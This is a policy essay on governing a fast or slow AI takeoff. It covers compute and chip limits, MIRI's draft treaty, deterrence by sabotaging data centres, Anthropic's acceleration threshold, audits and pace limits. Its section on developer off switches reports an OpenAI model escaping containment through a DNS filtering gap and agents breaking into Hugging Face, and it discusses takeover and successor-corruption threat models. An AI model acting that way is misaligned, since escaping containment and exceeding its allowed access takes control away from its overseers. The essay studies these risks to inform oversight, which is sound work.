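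The computing power of large data centres weakens the argument that training time rules out a takeoff of weeks. GPT-4.5 trained for at least 90 days. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic's site in New Carlisle could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight days, running at 30% of peak speed. Colossus 2 could do it in under three days. Real training runs would take longer, because training steps have to follow one another and the work can't be divided perfectly among the chips. A new model also needs testing. Even so, several complete training runs at the scale of a leading model could plausibly fit into six weeks at one large site.

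Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers found the efficient methods while their number of chips was growing quickly, and they used most of those chips for experiments. Small final training runs don't show that developers would have made the same discoveries with a fixed number of chips.

### How far a doubling is from a takeoff in weeks

At the old rate of about sixfold a year, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take almost four years. If AI has made efficiency improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the same gain would take 15 to 19 months. For the gain to take only six weeks, efficiency would have to improve about 33 times as fast as it did at the old rate. By Cotra's square rule, researchers would need to work about 1,100 times as fast as they could without AI, compared with perhaps ten times now.

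That gap is large, but it could shrink quickly. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI was adding only 20% to the pace of progress in May, compared with 70% in November. If AI's contribution kept growing 3.5-fold every six months, progress would reach the required pace in early 2028. This extrapolates from two uncertain numbers and ignores every bottleneck, but it shows that a modest doubling now is compatible with a takeoff that begins less than two years later and lasts only weeks.

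The past year fits Christiano's account of how self-improvement begins better than it fits Yudkowsky's. AI helped a little with research before it helped a lot, with no sudden jump from almost no help to runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky's stronger prediction, that progress would accelerate rapidly as AI took over the research, has so far done better than the sceptics' prediction that it wouldn't. Neither prediction has been tested at the point where AI replaces the last human researchers.

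The evidence gives less support to the idea that one project will leave the rest behind. OpenAI's models were the first to start improving faster, and they led for a while before Anthropic's did the same and caught up. Hanson expected the lead to change hands like this. However, the public learns about unreleased models late or not at all, and a company whose AI was speeding up its research would have good reason to keep its best model to itself. METR's investigation alone took eleven weeks, nearly twice as long as a six-week takeoff.

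## Governing a takeoff of weeks at one site

Governments usually take far longer to act than the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear weapons treaty on and off for nine years, according to the notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A legislature might still be holding hearings when a six-week takeoff ended.

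If Yudkowsky is right about the speed, rules can work only if they are already in force when the takeoff begins. Inspectors would need to be in place by then, with their powers already approved. Governments would also have to accept the downsides of these rules while the evidence was weak, because the strongest evidence would be the takeoff itself.

### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

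Yudkowsky called for such rules in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every AI chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the ban built a large cluster, the others should be prepared to destroy it by airstrike. He wanted nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

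His main reason was that people would get only one try. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that had killed everyone. Because this argument is about irreversible mistakes, it would apply to a slow takeoff too. Speed makes the problem worse by shortening the time between the first clear warning and the point of no return, so a government would have to do more of its preparation before the warning.

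In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, turned these demands into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until there was a known way to build it safely, which they think might take decades. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

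### A limit on training and a limit on chips

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and its developer would have to show officials all the code and data. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further only up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

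These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. A training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. Kaplan gives 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is a hundred times the limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training, and inspectors can check it. But nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver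 should brake hard. It admits that its figure of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a gamble that this won't be enough to produce superintelligence with the methods people have when the agreement starts.

The second limit is on hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. This supports the first limit by restricting how fast a cluster anywhere else could compute. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and running at half their peak would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

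Repeating one of the largest recent training runs on only 16 chips would take about 2,000 years. Such a run might use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is about Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of them at half utilisation perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the run would take 6.25 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds. With 8-bit arithmetic it would still take about 1,000 years. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, also wouldn't fit in the chips' memory.

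### Why the draft restricts research too

That margin is so large only if algorithms stay as they are. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, the same number of operations produces a much better model every year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, though MIRI has since noted that the recent trend looks much faster.

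| Years of further progress | Earlier run that 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match, at sixfold a year | The same, at threefold a year | Time for 16 chips to match a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 330 years |
| 2 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 55 years |
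| 3 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9 years |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 months |

After three years, a legal training run could achieve what took about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start. After four years, somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could train a model like Grok 4 in 18 months. If AI already makes efficiency improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, as Cotra estimates, the first three years of this progress would take 12 to 14 months. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and think it would be wrong in any case.

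The table probably exaggerates how quickly small clusters would become dangerous. At the slower pace that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, three years of progress would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.4 instead of 216. Developers also found many of their improvements through large experiments, which the agreement would forbid. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, and another such jump might give inspectors very little warning.

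The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments have some experience with such restrictions. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even at a private company.

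Such a ban is easier to enforce if few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in their organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and, if they needed it, asylum.

This plan's weakness is that it mostly relies on watching people. Inspectors can ask an engineer what she is working on, but thousands of copies of a model could do the same research without visible signs such as job changes or conference attendance. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very much. Their draft therefore concentrates on training, and they warn that checking what existing models are doing would be much harder.

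A year later, AI was probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic noticeably. An agreement that came into force now would have to control how companies run their existing models as well as how they train new ones. For a takeoff in weeks, controls on existing models matter more than the exact training limit, because the software loop can start from a model a developer has already trained.

The limit on further training would help somewhat. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just over the draft's limit, so larger rounds of reinforcement learning would be illegal. But changes to a model's tools and instructions don't change its parameters, so they wouldn't count as training.

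### Inspectors who are already there

A big data centre such as Colossus 2 could break the training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 37 minutes, assuming it ran at 30% of its peak speed (about 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second) and could divide the work perfectly. Inspectors who arrived the next day would be too late to prevent it.

The draft therefore provides for continuous checks at every declared site. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description of it. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would make it very difficult to train a new model but still allow existing ones to run. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't verify. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually allow much of this to be done remotely, but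 Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

The time limits in the draft show which steps a coalition could still take once a takeoff had begun.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing from the agreement | 12 months' notice |
| Moving large clusters to declared sites | 120 days |
| Updating the register of chips | Every 90 days |
| Announcing a transfer of chips | At least 14 days ahead |
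| Answering another country's complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| Opening a suspected site to inspectors | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| Tightening the limits in an emergency | Immediately, for up to 30 days |

The first three take longer than a six-week takeoff, so they would have to be routine long before one began. The last three are fast enough to be useful during a takeoff, but only if countries can agree to use them. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft that accompanies the book has a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Great powers would be less likely to sign that version, but it would be more useful against them.

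Small clusters may also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

On the same assumptions as the two-year figure for 16 chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in just over three years. Inspectors might therefore miss a violation of the treaty, but they would have a fair chance of stopping anyone from secretly training one of the largest models, as long as the restrictions on research held.

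### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The agreement would therefore have to cover other countries.

The coalition would do this mainly by controlling hardware. Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the coalition. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, so outsiders would struggle to get advanced chips if Taiwan and the Netherlands joined. MIRI also expects the chips that outsiders already own to wear out or become obsolete. Members could share the coalition's monitored computing clusters for safe uses. Countries that refused to join would face import bans on their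 AI services and perhaps wider sanctions.

If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to take "protective actions". These start with trade restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks, seizing chips, and bombing a data centre. A country that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate, though they could later review whether the attack was justified. Yudkowsky's article had already called for airstrikes. The draft adds conditions meant to keep a strike from turning into a war, but nobody knows whether a nuclear-armed target would respect them.

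Denying chips to outside countries gains time but can't guarantee safety. MIRI accepts that research in those countries could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, though it expects this to take a country with few chips many years. That estimate seems reasonable if progress depends on large experiments, but it would be wrong if Byrnes is right that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop brain-like AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if a method needing far less computing power succeeded.

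Scher and colleagues also warn that, because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a coalition member could expel the inspectors and try to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If countries had destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because they are useful and because they think inspectors can monitor them. This choice is easier to defend if a takeoff takes years than if it takes weeks, since the chips in a single declared data centre could then be enough for such an attempt to succeed.

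### Would a slower takeoff need rules this strict?

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, doubts that most people worried about AI should support such rules. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, she calls their chip controls "the conclusion of a very specific set of beliefs". On this view, the danger comes from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that improves its own code so well that its hardware hardly matters. She argues that if progress is continuous instead, people will have more than one chance to get it right. She also thinks the controls would be impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy. She was criticising the book's limit of eight chips, which is half the limit in the draft.

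Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's argument doesn't need foom. An AI that people don't know how to control could take over even if it became more capable slowly, and several AI systems could do so together. He points out that Sable, the book's fictional AI, becomes superintelligent only after it has taken over. Harms also argues that having only one chance has nothing to do with speed. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, existing spacecraft would be useful, but people might still have only one attempt to deflect it.

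In the comments, Collier agreed that "foom" had been the wrong word. She still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between earlier AI systems and the first dangerous one, since otherwise researchers could learn to control the dangerous one by studying its predecessors. She would have accepted the claim that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of disaster, but the book says disaster is certain. Another reader answered that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, and that any gradual story has to include a first time an AI's plan succeeds.

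Harms is right that the danger doesn't depend on foom, and Christiano's fear of an AI takeover doesn't depend on it either. But the danger alone doesn't show that 16 chips is the right limit. If dangerous systems developed over several years, governments could start with a much higher limit and lower it when weaker systems caused trouble. In a takeoff of weeks, they might not find out that the limit was too high until it was too late to fix it. Collier is therefore right that rules this strict depend on a particular view of AI progress, but how late the warning comes is a much more important part of that view than the number of AI systems.

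Harms says he has never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest that hardware hardly matters. If that were true, there would be little point in counting or controlling chips. But Yudkowsky's argument does imply that chips would matter less and less as an AI improved itself. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, 16 chips could do what 16,000 did before.

If Davidson's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, 16 H100s at 30% of their peak speed could run about five AI systems as efficient as a human brain. Five human-level researchers on a small cluster would probably not be a disaster, but after another thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same chips could run 5,000.

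Limits on chips can delay a fast takeoff, because a developer needs a lot of hardware to train and test the AI that starts it. They are a sensible policy before a takeoff but can do little about an AI that has already gone through one, so other measures are needed too. The limit also has to be low. A limit of 10,000 chips would be easier to enforce, but a few years of better algorithms could make it worthless.

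Collier's claim about the economy seems too strong. People could go on using the AI they already have, and few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. But the costs would be large. Much of the AI companies' research would become illegal, and industry and financial markets would lose money, according to the draft. Harms distinguishes becoming poorer from missing out on future gains. That distinction is fair for most people, but someone whose pension fund had invested heavily in AI could become poorer.

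### Threatening a rival's data centre

A treaty on this scale needs the consent of governments that distrust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrent that doesn't. It argues that any country that tries to dominate the others with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly interfere with training at first, then launch cyberattacks, and finally attack the data centres physically. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To reduce deaths, it suggests building data centres far from cities.

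A takeoff at one site is in one respect the easiest kind to threaten, because an attacker would need to hit only one target. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, and their locations are well known. But few developers keep everything in one place. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could each have lost a large site and kept most of their chips. A copy of the model could also be sent elsewhere within half an hour over a business internet connection, so an attack that destroyed the building might not destroy the AI.

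Knowing when to attack is the harder problem. A software-only takeoff runs on chips that are already busy, so the site's power use might barely change. METR struggled to interpret Anthropic's internal data even with the company's help. A foreign government would probably depend on spies, hacked computers or a whistleblower, and would have to act on very uncertain evidence.

There might be enough time for the attack itself. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm the two countries reportedly developed together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. But both countries had watched Iran's programme for years before these attacks. A government that started looking for targets only when a takeoff began would be unlikely to finish in six weeks.

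The threat of sabotage also has to deter a country before anyone carries it out. Suppose a country expects to reach superintelligence in three weeks and thinks its rivals will need five to notice and respond. It has little reason to fear them and may hurry. Its rivals can work this out too, so they may attack at the first suspicious sign, which could be an ordinary training run. Sabotage is therefore a poor answer to a takeoff in weeks, unless governments already have good inside information about one another's projects. With several years' notice, they could check their suspicions and start with milder threats.

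Deterrence would work much better with the inspectors that the MIRI draft provides, because agreed inspections would make the threat more credible and mistakes less likely. The draft, in turn, relies on the same attacks as a last resort.

### A developer's own off switch

The developer has the best chance of stopping a takeoff quickly, because it knows where its chips are and can see what they are running. Events at OpenAI in September 2026 showed how this can still go wrong.

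On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

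OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and announced stronger security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements had not been enough.

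OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

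This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If the new system had been in place in September, and an employee had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would still have had almost 19 minutes. That is very short compared with a takeoff of weeks, but it may be long enough for a model to send something out, so OpenAI's decision to disconnect training from the internet matters at least as much as the switch.

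The September model also did something obviously forbidden, whereas an AI that improved itself inside the data centre on its developer's instructions would break no rule and might set off no alarm. To stop it, someone would have to decide in advance how much acceleration was too much and measure it quickly enough. A halt also wouldn't stop copies that had already left the company's computers.

OpenAI has moved some way towards setting conditions in advance. It argued on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This condition could work even in a fast takeoff, because a run without the documents would stop by default. For now, though, OpenAI writes its own documents and decides whether they are good enough. A company that believed it was three weeks from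 superintelligence, with a rival four weeks away, would have a strong reason to approve them.

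## Governing a slower takeoff across many sites

If a takeoff lasts years, governments can begin with imperfect rules and improve them. OpenAI had a similar opportunity on a small scale in 2026, when the security improvements it announced in August proved insufficient in September but it had time to try again.

In a slower takeoff, several developers might have accidents like this at once, on chips in many places. At the end of 2025, only about 14% of OpenAI's compute was at its Abilene site, so an inspector there would have missed most of the company's work. Governments would have to inspect whole companies and keep track of who rents chips from whom.

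### How many corrections fit into a takeoff

How much anyone can learn depends on how far AI advances between checks. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. This useful outside check took about three months from report to review.

The table shows how much progress happens in three months at different speeds. The baseline is about tenfold growth in effective compute per year, roughly the pace before AI began to speed up research.

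| Pace of progress | Growth in effective compute during one three-month review | Full reviews during a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 times | 12 |
| About 80-fold a year, as at Anthropic recently | 3 times | 6 |
| Ten times the old pace | About 300 times | 1 |

A six-week takeoff would end before the first review was half finished. A four-month takeoff would hardly be better, because reviewers would have only one chance to find a problem and no time to check whether the repair had worked.

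Having more developers also means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous AI system. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control within three years is 14% with one developer, 54% with five and 95% with twenty. In practice the risks would be related, since developers use similar methods and can learn from one another's accidents. A failure might do less damage if other companies had AI of similar ability to help contain it.

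### The case for learning from weaker AI

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the view OpenAI's leaders held in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The writers didn't fully accept the argument but wanted to state it as strongly as they could.

The main idea is that a month during a takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful AI instead of guessing what it will be like. Legislators tend to respond to events, and ordinary people need time with a technology to learn to use it and protect themselves from it. Researchers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, if the steps between generations are small.

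Chips keep improving during a pause, so progress may jump when it ends. This can be an argument against pausing early. One reader guessed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. If so, a six-month pause gains six months at today's level of AI and loses three months at a more advanced level, so it is worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought they were ten times as valuable for safety research, which would mean the pause loses more than it gains.

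That calculation depends on how much of the progress comes from chips. Kaplan says algorithms have contributed more than compute in recent years. If chips account for only a fifth of progress, and research on algorithms stops during the pause, a six-month pause now would leave about five weeks less time later. The pause would then be worthwhile unless time later was more than five times as valuable as time now. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the argument doesn't settle whether to pause, but it gives a reason to restrict algorithms and chips together.

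A more basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Its speed may depend mostly on the technology. If so, a company that hurries now in the hope of a slower takeoff later may only make a fast one happen sooner. One reply includes the concession that developers have more control over when a takeoff starts than over how fast it goes. Rules based on the gradualist case therefore need some safeguards in case it is wrong.

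Preparing the rest of society depends less on that forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect organisations to set the pace of change, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer whichever company's AI is used to attack it, and it can learn from each incident what to improve next. Such measures suit a world with many developers because they work even against a developer that nobody is monitoring. They would probably do little against a hostile superintelligence.

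### Which lessons carry over

People who expect a sudden loss of control doubt that we can learn enough from weaker systems. An AI that couldn't successfully disobey may behave well for that reason alone. To find out how a much more capable AI behaves when it could take over, someone would have to give it the chance. Testing its abilities would also be hard, since people would have to judge answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

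In Forethought's study of intelligence explosions, Ord describes two problems that self-improvement adds. Faster research could mean larger jumps in ability between releases, so that society never gets to learn from AI of intermediate ability. A single AI with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt all its successors. This second problem is a serious objection to using each generation of AI to make the next one safe, because that method relies on the first generation being trustworthy.

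I would not conclude from this that the lessons are worthless.

Some lessons from weaker AI systems should carry over well to stronger ones. An automatic shutdown that fails with today's models would also fail with cleverer ones, so OpenAI's discovery of such a failure in September was useful whatever comes next. Lessons about an AI's goals are much less reliable. Regulators should therefore treat an accident with a weaker system as strong evidence of a problem, but give its good behaviour little weight as evidence of safety.

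### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic has the most developed rule tied to the pace of AI research. An earlier, stricter rule required it to stop training if its AI reached a certain level, unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

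Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the current threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), one of the two ways to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to this.

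The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic has to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. This is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done, since researchers also need chips and time for their experiments.

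Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly once it began preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, the company added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

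In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If they had, Anthropic took almost 17 weeks to announce it. That delay would be tolerable in a takeoff of several years, but a six-week takeoff would have ended well before the announcement.

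Cotra also thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold before it said so. Whether it had depends partly on the baseline, which the policy defines as the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly before late 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. METR's estimate that includes other developers' models is well short of a doubling.

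The rule is stronger for letting Anthropic act on expectations, because the research behind better benchmark scores is already finished by the time those scores confirm an acceleration. But outsiders have to trust the forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and it didn't state in the share-offering papers which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

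The exact date when AI begins to significantly accelerate AI research and development matters less than what happens afterwards. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its own models. It also plans more security research and more thorough tests of its models' goals. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

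These plans don't include slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will limit its pace only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. The threshold works reasonably well however many sites Anthropic uses, because it measures the company's overall progress. But it binds only Anthropic, and it leaves Anthropic to decide what to do after the warning.

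### Auditors and checks before release

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, covers more developers. Despite the name, it concerns AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have common standards.

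If a company's work is spread over many sites, auditing the company makes more sense than inspecting one building. An auditor can ask for records from every site, including rented ones. But the six companies are all American, and a Chinese developer or a smaller one with stolen models could continue unobserved. The commitments are also voluntary, which is a serious weakness if one company believes it is about to win.

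METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an audit's usefulness depends on its terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the company's claims from its internal report alone, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The following month, METR published an assessment of research acceleration based on much better access, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from the public. An auditor needs to see the important data and be free to report them to someone, who could be a regulator if publication would help rivals.

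A yearly audit report could help correct bad habits over a takeoff of several years. In a takeoff of weeks, auditors would be useful only if they were already watching the research and had the power to stop it.

The US government has also asked companies to hold back new models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners so that the government could assess it, then released it publicly on 9 July. Anthropic had earlier restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government directive prompted by concern about the models' hacking abilities.

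Checks before release protect the public from a model that is dangerous in customers' hands. They offer much less protection against a takeoff, because developers use new models for research before releasing them. As Brinsa points out, a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous one. These checks can work in a slow takeoff if developers release models often and keep few advances to themselves, but in a fast takeoff, superintelligence could exist before any developer applied to release a model.

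### Chips rented from abroad

Export controls used to focus on a chip's location, so a Chinese developer could avoid them by renting Nvidia chips in another country's data centre. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the American response in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Since 19 November, the US has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

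This rule suits a takeoff on scattered hardware better than a limit on the size of each building, because it takes account of who uses the chips. It could still miss a customer who rents a modest amount of computing power from each of many suppliers. Such a customer could easily divide small experiments and reinforcement learning attempts among suppliers, but not large pretraining runs, so the rule is likely to obstruct training a new model from scratch more than improving an existing one.

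Its effects should also take time to appear. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. Losing access would make a large difference over a takeoff of several years, but in a six-week takeoff it would matter mainly through the lead that American companies had already built.

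The rule does not slow those American companies. It may even make a local takeoff more likely by holding back their rivals, although it also leaves fewer leading developers to monitor. Whether this makes the world safer depends on what the leaders do with the extra time.

### Reporting how long each round takes

Some measures would be useful at any takeoff speed. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies already know when each round starts and ends, and reporting its length reveals much less about their methods than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

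Figures on how long each round of self-improvement takes would be harder to interpret than to collect. Suppose one company's last three rounds took 16, 12 and 9 weeks. If each later round also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the remaining rounds, however many there are, will fit into the next 27 weeks. Suppose another company reports 16, 12 and 10 weeks, a difference of only one week in the third round, but its rounds are approaching a minimum of eight weeks. It will complete only three more in the same 27 weeks.

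This is an example of Ord's general warning that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Regulators would do better to choose a minimum length for a round in advance, say six weeks, and intervene when rounds become shorter, because then they wouldn't have to know whether the trend would continue. Developers would also have to report each round as it finished, because a quarterly report could arrive after several rounds had finished.

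Data on research acceleration would help with the interpretation, including the test results at the previous year's scale that Davidson wants companies to publish. Publication lets outside researchers look for mistakes, and in a slow takeoff they would have time to find them. In a fast takeoff, the data would need to go straight to someone who could order a halt.

### Limits on the pace

A more direct approach is to limit how fast AI may improve. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI once proposed that leading developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. Ord mentions monthly limits and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

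If regulators could measure effective compute exactly, they could limit its growth to the old rate of tenfold a year, or about 21% a month. Anthropic's recent pace is about 44% a month. Under the limit, a thousandfold gain would take three years instead of 19 months. This would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one by law and give the gradualist approach the time it needs.

Regulators can't measure capability nearly that well. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so widely that a company accused of going twice as fast as allowed could plausibly deny going faster at all. Kinniment and colleagues also find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

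A compulsory wait between generations would be easier to check. If developers had to wait three months before using a new model to work on its successor, each could complete at most four generations a year. A six-week takeoff would then have to rely on adjustments to existing models, which Ord expects to run out fairly soon. The rule would have to cover models used only inside the company, and auditors would need access to the company's computing records to enforce it.

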